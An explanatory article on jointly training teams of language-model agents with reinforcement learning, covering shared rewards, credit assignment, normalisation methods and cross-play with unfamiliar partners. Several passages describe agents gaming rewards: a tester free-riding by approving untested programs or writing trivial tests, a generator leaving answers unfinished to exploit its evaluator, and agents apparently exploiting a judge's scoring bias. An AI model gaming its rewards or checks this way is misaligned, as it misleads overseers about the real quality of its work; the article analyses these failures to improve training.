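# Training teams of AI agents as one system, and testing whether they work with agents they were not trained with

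## What it means to train a team of AI agents as one system

Joint training, or end-to-end training, means updating the agents in a team together based on the outcome of their combined work, instead of training each one alone. An agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions over a series of steps. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Most joint training uses reinforcement learning. The agents attempt a task and receive a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts their networks to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

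Researchers developed most of the theory on small agents that play cooperative games, and now apply it to large language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language model agents with models in ordinary preference training, where the model receives one prompt, writes one response and gets one score. An agent acts over many steps, calls tools as well as writing text, and observes only part of an environment that changes between its actions.

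A small software team might have three language-model agents, each with its own role. The planner breaks a customer's request into steps, the coder writes the program, and the tester runs it and reports faults. Tests that none of the agents can see then check the finished program, and the team receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A role is separate from the model that fills it, since one model can fill all three roles under different instructions. Two coders may also differ in skill, or in habits such as how they name their files. Agent type means whatever distinguishes one possible teammate from another, including all of these differences. Team configuration means which agents are in the team, how many there are, which roles they fill, and who can communicate with whom.

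### Prompting, separate training and joint training

The easiest way to form a team is to leave the models as they are and assign roles through written instructions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The experimenters told one agent to lead and split up the problem, and told the other 999 to expect work from it. The agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database.

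Role instructions do not always matter much, however. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms were only asked to form teams, some were given roles such as core programming or play testing, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments the others had to accept. The games were poor in every case, and the prompt made little difference, but the choice of model made a large one. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 left most of their proposed code changes unmerged. Agents running Opus 4.8 avoided such conflicts mainly by rarely editing one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. On this task at least, the models' existing habits seem to have mattered more than the roles in the prompt.

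Developers can also train each agent alone. The coder practises on programming problems with complete specifications, the tester on programs with planted faults, and the planner on requests for which a grader scores the plan. Each agent's reward depends only on its own work. None of the three can come to rely on a particular teammate, because each trains without one. But the planner never learns which plans a coder can follow, and the coder never learns what makes a program easy to test.

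Under joint training, the whole team works on a request, the hidden tests score the finished program, and that score is used to update all three policies. If long steps lead the coder to make mistakes, the planner may learn to write shorter ones. This adaptation is the benefit of joint training and also the source of its main risk, since the plans may come to suit only this coder. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) contrasts such training with frameworks that coordinate language models through conversation and separate roles. It also lists several persistent difficulties of training a team: each agent learns while its partners are changing, results are sensitive to the method of evaluation, and it is hard to work out which agent's actions caused the team's success or failure, which is known as the credit assignment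 problem.

### The decentralised decision process

The standard mathematical description of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for agents that share a goal but not their information. In slightly more recent notation it has these parts:

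- **Agents**, numbered i = 1, …, n. In the software team n = 3.
- **States** s, each a full description of the situation: the request, the files, all messages sent so far and the hidden tests.
- **Actions** aᵢ for each agent. Together they form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- **Transition probabilities** P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after joint action a in state s.
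- **Private observations** oᵢ, the part of the situation that reaches agent i. The coder may receive the plan without the customer's original request.
- **One shared reward** R(s, a), the same number for every agent.

A process also has a horizon H, the number of steps, and often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Each agent acts on its own history hᵢ of observations and actions, through a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). The joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is the collection of these local policies. Training aims to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

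J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) ]

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) writes the joint policy as a product, π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ). The product form means that no agent can base its choice on what only a teammate has observed. Information passes between agents only through actions that change what others observe, such as sending a message or editing a file.

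The description also fits language models with little change. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), each model's prompt is its local observation. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) treats the models' responses as the joint action. The environment collects these responses, updates the state of the task, and returns new observations and a reward.

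Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, and an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. With one agent that has full information, the corresponding problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The proof uses a puzzle that also shows why partners matter. The environment picks two positions on a grid and reveals one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its position, and the pair avoids a penalty only if both tiles could belong to a single valid tiling of the grid. To avoid the penalty on every pair of positions, both agents must use the same tiling. A grid may allow many valid tilings, and two agents using different ones will sometimes fail even though neither has made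 a mistake. The choice of tiling is a convention, meaning an arbitrary choice that works only because the partner makes the matching one.

### How a shared reward changes the agents

Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge whether a reward was good or bad for the task at hand. The classic method, REINFORCE, subtracts a baseline from the reward and makes the sampled response more likely in proportion to what remains. Group Relative Policy Optimization, now a standard algorithm for language models, takes its baseline from repeated attempts. The system runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. The result is the group-relative advantage:

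A = (R − mean of group) / standard deviation of group

Suppose the software team attempts one request four times and passes the hidden tests once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures somewhat less likely. If all four attempts had passed, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the team would learn nothing from that request.

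*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a simple extension to teams: the agents act together, the shared team return is the score, and every agent's update uses the same advantage. This avoids a central critic, a separate network that estimates how well the team is doing, which takes a lot of compute and is unstable with large models. However, the shared advantage doesn't distinguish between the agents' contributions. In the example, the planner, coder and tester all receive +1.73 for the successful attempt, even if the tester approved the program without running it. The tester can then learn to free-ride, leaving demanding work to its partners while sharing in the reward.

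All four attempts in the group come from the same team, so the advantage measures how well an action worked with these particular teammates. If the coder has learned to read the planner's private abbreviations, an abbreviated plan earns as much as a clear one, and it may earn more if it leaves the coder more room to work. The formula does not penalize a plan that another coder could not read.

### Self-play, cross-play and best-of-N

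Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was trained with. Cross-play means testing together agents that come from separate training runs and have never met. For a task with two roles, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, score the cross-play of agents i and j by trying them both ways round:

J(i, j) = ½ [ J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2) ]

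One of their test games, Cat & Dog, shows how much self-play and cross-play scores can differ. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can instead quit for a small reward. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, and a pair that has settled on either one scores 10 in self-play. If Alice follows one and Bob the other, they score −10. If separate training runs settled on each convention equally often, cross-play among them would average 0. Removing the wall scores 5 with any sensible partner, so it is worse than using the light in self-play but better, on average, with an unfamiliar partner.

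Hayler and colleagues gave this game to language models without training them on it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on means cat" and coordinated well with itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points, but two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. Greater capability did not reliably help. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

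Even copies of the same model do not automatically agree. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of the animal, so the light gave Bob no information. None of these models had trained as a team on the game, so overfitting to a training partner does not explain the failures. A low cross-play score shows that two agents work poorly together, but finding out why requires other evidence.

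A team also has to justify the resources it uses by comparison with agents that do not cooperate. Best-of-N means running N independent agents and counting a success if any one of them succeeds. If a single agent solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.3 and N = 3, this is about 0.66. A planner, coder and tester that together solve half of their tasks would therefore do better than one such agent but worse than three working independently, provided that someone can recognise the correct answer among the three. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the success rate of best-of-N, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name.

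A fair comparison also requires matching budgets. Anthropic compared a communicating swarm with independent agents in a search for software flaws. The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the swarm processed about four times as much text and could look in more places. The two methods found flaws at comparable cost within the parts of the code assigned to the independent agents. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems can perform better or worse than a single agent, depending on the configuration.

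### How a deployed team can differ from the trained one

Partner generalisation is how well an agent performs with teammates it did not train with. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" when the agent must cooperate well on first meeting, without time to adapt, and "ad hoc teamwork" when it can adapt to teammates it does not control while working with them. Teammates are one of several things that can change between training and use.

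| Change | In the software team | In the decision process |
|---|---|---|
| New partner in the same role | A coder from a separate training run of the same model | Another policy πᵢ |
| New underlying model | A coder built on another company's model | Another policy πᵢ, often with different skills |
| New role set | A security reviewer replaces the tester | Different actions and observations |
| New team size | Three coders instead of one | A different n |
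| New communication links | The tester can no longer message the planner | Different observations |
| New task | A database instead of a website | Different states, transitions or rewards |

Ordinary cross-play covers the top two rows, where a different policy is used in an otherwise unchanged process. These two rows are worth separating because a coder from another run of the same model may share most of the old coder's habits, so success with it is weak evidence about a coder from another company. When the model changes and the score falls, the new coder may be a worse programmer or just unfamiliar to the team, and it's impossible to tell which from the team's score alone.

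Changing the size of a team requires a bigger change to the formal model than changing a partner, because the standard Dec-POMDP fixes the number of agents, n, in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) extends the Dec-POMDP with actions that create and remove agents, to describe systems in which a lead agent starts helpers as it works.

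A team's success on new tasks doesn't show whether its agents can work with new partners. Suppose that during training the planner learned to mark optional steps with an asterisk, and the coder learned to skip those steps when time was short. This habit works for websites, databases and other programs the team has never built, so testing the same pair on thousands of unfamiliar requests would not reveal the problem: a new coder might read the asterisk as emphasis and do those steps first. Similarly, success with a new coder on old requests doesn't show how the team would do on new ones.

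A small change can make a task new to a model. Hayler and colleagues translated the description of the game Cat & Dog into German without changing any payoffs. Qwen3-14B, one of the models that had played safe in English, became more likely to end the game early.

### Large teams in late 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice because laboratories run large teams of agents and have begun to train models to work in them. According to Zhang, the clearest public example of trained coordination is Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which reports up to 300 sub-agents for its K2.6 system. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but according to Zhang neither company has said publicly whether it trains for coordination itself. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Agents* describes a team that works on making Claude "coordinate with groups of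 other agents at many different scales". The team's methods range from the software around the model to fine-tuning, which is further training of the model itself, but the listing does not mention training several agents together.

The agents in such teams can come from different developers. Hayler and colleagues point to the coding tool Cursor, where agents built on different providers' models already write code together, and Moonshot has released a research preview of coordination across vendors. A planner trained with one company's coding agent may therefore have to work with another company's.

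## Setting up joint training: rewards, credit and shared or separate weights

To train a team jointly, a developer has to decide which agents to update, what to compare each action with, how to divide the reward, and whether the agents share weights. These choices affect how well the team learns and what each agent learns to expect of its teammates. Few researchers have measured the second effect, so most claims about it are inferences from how the methods work.

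### Training against a fixed partner

The simplest arrangement is to update one agent and leave its partner unchanged. *MAPoRL* (Park, 2025) uses a small game to show why this can fail. Two agents work on a question over several turns, and in each turn an agent either collaborates or works independently. Independent work earns a reward of R_ind. Collaboration earns a higher reward, R_syn, once the agents have made a threshold number of collaborative moves. Before that, it earns only R_col, which is less than R_ind.

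In the two-turn case that Park solves, the agents reach the threshold only if both collaborate in the first turn. An agent that works independently throughout earns 2R_ind. An agent that collaborates in the first turn earns R_col for that turn. If its partner collaborated too, it earns R_syn in the second turn, and if not, it can go back to independent work for R_ind. Let p be the chance that the partner collaborates in the first turn. Collaborating is then the better choice when

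R_col + p·R_syn + (1 − p)·R_ind > 2R_ind

With p = ½ this becomes Park's condition for collaborating, R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col.

Suppose R_ind = 1, R_col = 0.5 and R_syn = 2.5. Collaborating then earns more than working alone whenever p is above 1/3. If a fixed partner collaborates only 10% of the time, an agent that tries to collaborate earns 1.65 on average, against 2 for working alone. Training will teach the agent to work alone, which is the right response to this partner, and longer training will not change that. If both agents learn, each can make collaboration more rewarding for the other, and a pair that always collaborates earns 3 each. Joint training does not guarantee this outcome, because if both agents start with a p below 1/3, the rewards push them both towards working alone.

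One remedy is to add a reward for helping the partner. In MAPoRL, language models first answer a question separately and then discuss it over several turns. A verifier, a model trained to judge whether answers are correct, scores every answer. An agent's reward includes the score of its current answer and the scores of all agents' answers in later turns, with less weight on more distant turns. MAPoRL calls this an influence-aware reward. An agent that points out a partner's mistake can earn credit when the partner corrects it, even if its own answer did not improve. The reward also includes bonuses for corrective and persuasive exchanges.

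This training raised the score of Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.4 billion parameters, from 65.0% to 81.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, according to figures in *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The 65.0% score is for the untrained model answering directly, so the gain includes the effects of both discussion and training. Park also reports that the benefits of joint training carried over to kinds of task the agents had not trained on.

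Park concludes that training individual models alone is not enough to produce effective collaboration, but the evidence is more limited than this conclusion suggests. Park compares a fixed partner with a jointly trained one only in the small game. The language-model experiments, including those with mixed underlying models and those on new tasks, compare teams of only trained agents with teams of only untrained ones. They show that trained agents work well with each other, but don't test how well one would work with an untrained partner.

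Zhao and colleagues tested more directly what happens when agents train alone. In their Plan-Path task, a team has to find a route across a 10 × 10 grid. One agent writes and runs programs that search for a route, and the other checks the results and gives the final list of moves. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two agents reached 11.0% and 14.5% when each trained and worked alone. Teaming them up raised this to only 16.0%, while agents that trained together reached 96.0%. Combining individually trained agents therefore helped very little on this task. Neither of those agents had trained with any partner, though, so the result doesn't rule out that training with a suitable fixed partner would have worked.

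Joint training may itself make agents dependent on their training partners and verifier. An agent whose partner almost always collaborates has no reason to learn when to stop collaborating. With a less helpful partner, it would keep making the first collaborative move and earn only R_col. MAPoRL's agents also see the verifier's scores in their prompts, so they may come to rely on them when deciding whether to trust a teammate. Both effects are inferences, and the second would matter wherever a team works without the verifier it trained with.

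### Comparing like with like

When several agents are learning, the training algorithm needs a fair way to compare their actions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) provides one when each attempt is a single response, because every response in a group answers the same prompt, so differences in reward reflect differences in the responses.

Teams that work over several turns break this condition. Suppose a coder writes a program, a tester writes tests for it, and both then revise their work. In the second turn, the coder's prompt contains the earlier program and tests, which differ between attempts. If the first program was nearly right in attempt A and badly wrong in attempt B, the second response in A will probably score higher even if the coder made the better revision in B. Comparing only responses to identical prompts does not help, because each prompt after the first turn occurs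 only once. The reward in a group of one equals the group's mean, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the group comparison to the team as a whole, and train models to write and code together. Zhao and colleagues instead change how the attempts are made. Their method, AT-GRPO, forms a separate group for each agent at each turn:

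1. When an agent's turn comes, it produces K different responses to the same prompt. In the experiments K = 4.
2. The environment scores all K responses, and each one's advantage comes from comparing it with the other responses in this group.
3. The system carries out the response with the highest reward and drops the rest. The next agent continues from the result.
4. At the end, each response helps to update the policy that produced it, including the responses that the system did not carry out.

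With two agents and four turns, this takes up to 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 responses. Four complete attempts would take the same number, but only their first responses would have identical prompts.

AT-GRPO also gives each agent a reward for its own work. Agent i's reward is

rᵢ = α·r_team + rᵢ_local

where α sets the weight of the team's result. Zhao and colleagues used α = 1 without tuning it. In the coding team, r_team is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own program's pass rate, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. If the coder's program passes 80% of the hidden tests and the correct program passes half of the tester's tests, the coder gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the tester 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

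A local reward discourages free-riding, since a tester that writes faulty tests loses reward even when the coder succeeds. But a tester can still earn the full local reward with trivial tests, because a correct program passes them. Only the reward for the team's result encourages it to find real faults, and a strong coder may produce good results without the tester's help.

The results below are percentages of tasks solved. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, and AIME and OlympiadBench are sets of competition mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

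| Task and model size | One agent, trained | Team, untrained | Team, ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared model | AT-GRPO, one model per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Path, 1.7B | 11.0 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Plan-Path, 8B | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban, 1.7B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Sokoban, 8B | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 1.7B | 18.8 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
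| LiveCodeBench, 8B | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests, 8B | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench, 1.7B | 23.8 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 35.2 |
| OlympiadBench, 8B | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

AT-GRPO's grouping helped most on Sokoban with the larger model, which reached 98%, compared with 30% under ordinary GRPO. On Plan-Path, ordinary GRPO did as well as AT-GRPO with the same model. The smaller model solved few Sokoban puzzles under any method. Ordinary GRPO made the 8B team worse than its untrained version on every coding and mathematics test, which fits the argument that unfair comparisons distort training.

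On several tasks, however, much of the team's advantage over a single agent existed before any joint training. The untrained 8B team solved 71% of Plan-Path tasks, against 12% for one untrained agent, and training barely improved the team's results on OlympiadBench. Tools can also matter more than training. On GSM8K with Phi-3-mini, an untrained pair in which one agent checked the reasoning with code scored 84.4%, more than MAPoRL's trained team. Training with AT-GRPO raised the pair's score to 88.7%.

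Carrying out only the best response may make agents depend on good responses from their teammates. During training, each agent continues from the best of four responses by its teammate. In use, it normally gets the teammate's only response, which will on average be worse. I infer from this sampling method that the agents may get little practice at recovering from a teammate's ordinary mistakes, and a weaker new partner would make more of them. Zhao and colleagues did find that their trained agents depend on their positions in the team, since swapping the two agents' policies undid nearly all of the gain on Plan-Path.

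### Rewards on different scales

AT-GRPO never compares one agent's response with another's. Simpler methods normalize all of the agents' rewards with a single mean and standard deviation, which causes trouble when the agents' rewards differ in level or spread. Suppose over four attempts a solver earns 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a checker earns 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The eight rewards together have a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation of about 0.396, but the solver's own mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the checker's are 0.85 and 0.05.

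| Agent | Reward | Advantage with pooled statistics | Advantage with the agent's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1 | +0.82 | +1 |
| Solver | 0 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Checker | 0.9 | +0.57 | +1 |
| Checker | 0.8 | +0.32 | −1 |

With pooled statistics, training reinforces everything the checker does, including its worse answers, because even a reward of 0.8 is above the common mean. With statistics computed from the checker's rewards alone, training favors the answers that earned 0.9.

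Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, propose this kind of separate normalisation for teams of language models. In their experiments all agents receive the same reward R for the outcome, so one might expect the scales to match. They differ because some agents act more often than others, and more often in some attempts than in others. For each agent k, Dr. MAS takes the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of R over every step on which that agent acted. The advantage becomes

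A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

For example, suppose a team makes five attempts at a question. Four succeed, each with one call to a search agent, and one fails after four calls. The mean reward across the five attempts is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives each of the search agent's actions an advantage of +0.5 in the successful attempts and −2 in the failed one. Dr. MAS instead calculates the mean and standard deviation over the search agent's own eight actions. Both are 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1.

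Feng and colleagues proved that the mismatch also affects the size of the updates. Apart from a correction term that they found to be usually small, common statistics multiply the average squared size of agent k's gradient, the vector that sets the direction and size of a weight change, by

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ²

where μ and σ are the common mean and standard deviation. In the example this is (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16, or about 2.1. With the agent's own statistics it is 1. When the factor becomes very large, a single update can undo much of what the agent has learned.

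The clearest example came from a team that answered questions by searching for information. A verifier agent decided whether the team needed more evidence, a search agent looked for it, and an answer agent wrote the reply. When each agent had its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent, and its accuracy averaged 28.0%. With Dr. MAS, accuracy averaged 43.8%, slightly above the 42.1% of a single trained agent. Using only each agent's own mean reward gave 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so differences between agents in the spread of their rewards mattered more than differences in their average reward.

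The effect was much smaller elsewhere. When the three search agents shared one 7B model, accuracy rose only from 41.5% to 42.5%. On mathematics, a solver and a verifier built on Qwen3 models gained 2.2 to 4.5 points over ordinary GRPO. Separate normalisation seems to help mainly by protecting against occasional severe failures.

Dr. MAS gives every agent a suitable scale but does not determine which agents deserve credit, so a tester that approves programs without running them can still free-ride. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems they leave open. An agent's statistics also depend on the situations its teammates create. If the verifier requests searches only for hard questions, the search agent practises only on those, and it may do unnecessary work when paired with a new verifier that also requests searches for easy ones. No experiment in *Dr. MAS* tests this.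 In one experiment, a team with a 7B verifier and search and answer agents built on a 3B model performed about as well as an all-7B team at 41.8% lower cost. But the mixed team had trained together, so this result doesn't show that a developer could swap in a smaller model after training.

### Credit from an AI judge

Moonshot AI avoided the credit problem in its Kimi K2.5 system by freezing the sub-agents, as Zeng, Wu and colleagues note in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026). Another approach is to have a language model judge each agent's actions. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) introduces a method called MAPPA, in which a model called the coach scores each action from 0 to 10. The coach receives the agent's role, the information the agent had, what it did, and any results from its tools. If an agent reports that it can't find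 a file, the coach can give a low score to the earlier agent that should have saved it, without penalizing the agent that reported the problem. Scoring each action also provides useful feedback from attempts that fail completely, which a single reward for success cannot do.

Li and colleagues trained a team of three agents to solve math problems. One drafted a solution, one checked it by running code, and one gave the final answer. Each had its own weights. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 66.7% on AIME 2025 and from 78.1% to 85.9% on AMC, an easier competition. With a 1.5B model, it rose by 5.0 points on AIME and 17.2 on AMC. When each agent could read only the previous agent's message, the 4B team started lower, at 37.5% on AIME, and gained 5.8 points.

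These figures probably overstate the benefit. The tests had only 30 and 32 problems, each result comes from a single training run, and the higher figure in each comparison is the best one reached at any point in training. The comparison is also with untrained teams, so it shows the effect of the whole training procedure, but not how much the coach's detailed scores add over a simple reward for correct answers.

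A second team built predictive models from data. One agent prepared the data, another chose and trained a model, and a third produced the predictions. After 11 passes through the training tasks, the team's success rate had risen from 50.0% to 66.7%, but by pass 21 it had fallen to 58.3%. Only classification tasks, where the team predicts a category, declined. Their success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.2%, then fell back to 43.8%. On regression tasks, where the team predicts a number, it rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there, while the predictions became more accurate.

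Li and colleagues found that the coach gave all three agents higher scores on regression tasks throughout. For the agent that prepared the data, the difference grew from 1.15 to 1.67 points out of 10. They suggest that the agents learned to exploit this bias. The agents could not choose their tasks, so the likely mechanism is the one in the checker example above. MAPPA normalises scores over all agents and tasks together, so average work on a regression task can score above the common mean and be reinforced, while equally good work on a classification task scores below it.

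But the evidence for this drift is weak. The held-out test had only 16 attempts at classification, so the rise and fall there amount to two attempts. Some of the coach's higher scores for regression may also have been deserved, since the team was better at regression from the start. Normalising each task type separately would be a simple way to test whether the preference caused the drift.

The same normalisation may also treat agents unequally depending on when they act. MAPPA credits each action with its own score plus the scores of later actions, so an agent benefits from helping those that follow. If three agents act once each and all score 0.7, their totals are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7. The common mean is 1.4, so the formula reinforces the first agent's action and discourages the last agent's, although the coach rated them equally. It would take an experiment to show how much this matters in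 practice.

A coach could make a team either more or less dependent on its particular members. It might give a low score to a plan full of private abbreviations, which a reward based only on the outcome would not penalise. But agents may also learn whatever conventions the coach rewards. The data team passes its work along in files with fixed names, and the coach penalises an agent whose files are missing. A new agent that saved equally good work under another name would break the sequence. Li and colleagues did not test either possibility with new teammates.

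### One shared model or one per role

The developer must also choose whether all roles use the same trained weights. With a shared model, the agents differ only in their instructions and what they observe, and each role's experience updates the same weights. With a separate model for each role, the coder's training can't damage the tester's skills, but the tester learns nothing from the coder's experience.

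Zeng and colleagues compared the two arrangements in three kinds of team:

- In an **evaluator team**, a generator answers a question and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism. On mathematics problems the generator has up to three tries.
- In a **voting team**, three generators answer independently and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
- In an **orchestrator team**, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

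They trained each team on mathematics and on programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They froze the base model and trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Either all roles shared one adapter, or each role had its own, in which case the three generators or three workers shared one. There were 36 runs in all.

In the most useful comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a single agent to answer questions on its own, then put copies of it in every role of a team with no further training, so none had practised working with other agents. The table gives the percentages of mathematics problems solved.

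| Team and model size | Untrained | Trained, separate adapters | Trained, shared adapter | Copies of an agent trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, 0.6B | 11.3 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 32.8 |
| Evaluator, 1.7B | 28.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| Evaluator, 4B | 48.2 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Voting, 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
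| Orchestrator, 0.6B | 13.0 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
| Orchestrator, 1.7B | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 58.5 |
| Orchestrator, 4B | 54.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

Joint training improved every team over its untrained version, but copies of the agent trained alone matched or beat the jointly trained voting and orchestrator teams. On mathematics, only the evaluator team with separate adapters beat those copies at every model size. On programming, that team beat the copies at 0.6B and 1.7B but lost to them at 4B, scoring 30.3% against 39.3%. Each experiment was run only once, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about two points as ties.

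This seems to conflict with the Plan-Path result, where agents trained separately made a poor team, but the tasks differ. On Plan-Path, one agent has to use the programs and results that the other produces. In the voting and orchestrator teams, several agents solve the same problem side by side, so they mostly need to be good at solving it. Zeng and colleagues recommend the agent trained alone as the first baseline. This advice matters more if partners will change, since such an agent has never adapted to particular teammates.

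The evaluator team is an example of that adaptation. Responses were limited to 5,120 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the generator learned to leave difficult answers unfinished and complete them after the evaluator sent them back. With the 0.6B model and separate adapters, the generator's first-try accuracy fell from 21% to 12% between steps 100 and 200 of training, while the team's accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. At step 200, an agent trained alone got 26% right on its only try.

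However, the generator may not have come to depend on this particular evaluator. Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer, and with the two larger models, the team did about as well as before. The generator needed another turn, and any partner that gave it one would probably have worked. With the 0.6B model, the team did worse with the rule, because the evaluator had often supplied the answer in its criticism. A generator that receives answers this way depends on its partner's ability as well as on getting another turn. The length limit also explains part of the team's lead. With a limit of 15,360 tokens, one 4B agent trained alone scored 76.3% in a single response, slightly more than the evaluator team.

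Separate adapters had a higher peak score than a shared one in eight of nine comparisons on mathematics and eight of nine on programming, though some differences were very small. One reason was that a shared adapter learned unevenly from the different roles. The training method averages over the tokens in each response before combining the responses, so an aggregator's brief choice counts as much as a generator's long solution, and each token in that choice counts for far more. On mathematics, the short responses accounted for much more than an equal share of the update, and the agents that solved the problems learned slowly.

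Zeng and colleagues corrected for this in the 1.7B voting team by giving longer responses more weight. The shared adapter then made 90% of its comparable gain in 136 steps instead of 281, while separate adapters took 109. The corrected team also peaked at about the same accuracy as the team with separate adapters.

Separate adapters had a different weakness, which was that accuracy could fall later in training. In the 4B voting team, accuracy on mathematics reached 68.1% at step 100 and fell to 54.9% by step 215. The three generators produced three times as many responses as the aggregator, so their shared adapter took three optimisation steps for every one taken by the aggregator's adapter. The 1.7B voting team had declined in the same way, and combining the three steps into one larger step prevented the decline for as long as the researchers followed the run. A team saved after its peak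 may therefore fail with new partners because its training has deteriorated, so it should be tested with its own members first.

In other experiments, neither separate nor shared models were consistently better. In Zhao and colleagues' 1.7B teams, separate models scored higher on LiveCodeBench (24.0% to 20.9%), and a shared model scored higher on OlympiadBench (39.6% to 35.2%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that coding and testing are distinct skills, while the two mathematics roles overlap enough that training in one helps with the other. With Dr. MAS on mathematics, separate models scored 2.1 points higher at 4B, and a shared model scored 1.6 points higher at 8B.

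Sharing a model and using separate models probably make agents depend on their training partners in different ways. Agents that share a model always train with a partner that has the same habits, so an unclear message may succeed because the reader would have written it the same way. A model from another company would lack those habits. Agents with separate models must write messages that a different network can understand, but each meets only one other network in each role and can learn its peculiarities. A shared model has experience of every role, which might help it anticipate what an unfamiliar coder or tester needs. None of these experiments paired a trained agent with a separately trained partner, so they cannot show which kind of dependence is worse.

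## Recognising a team that has overfitted to its own members

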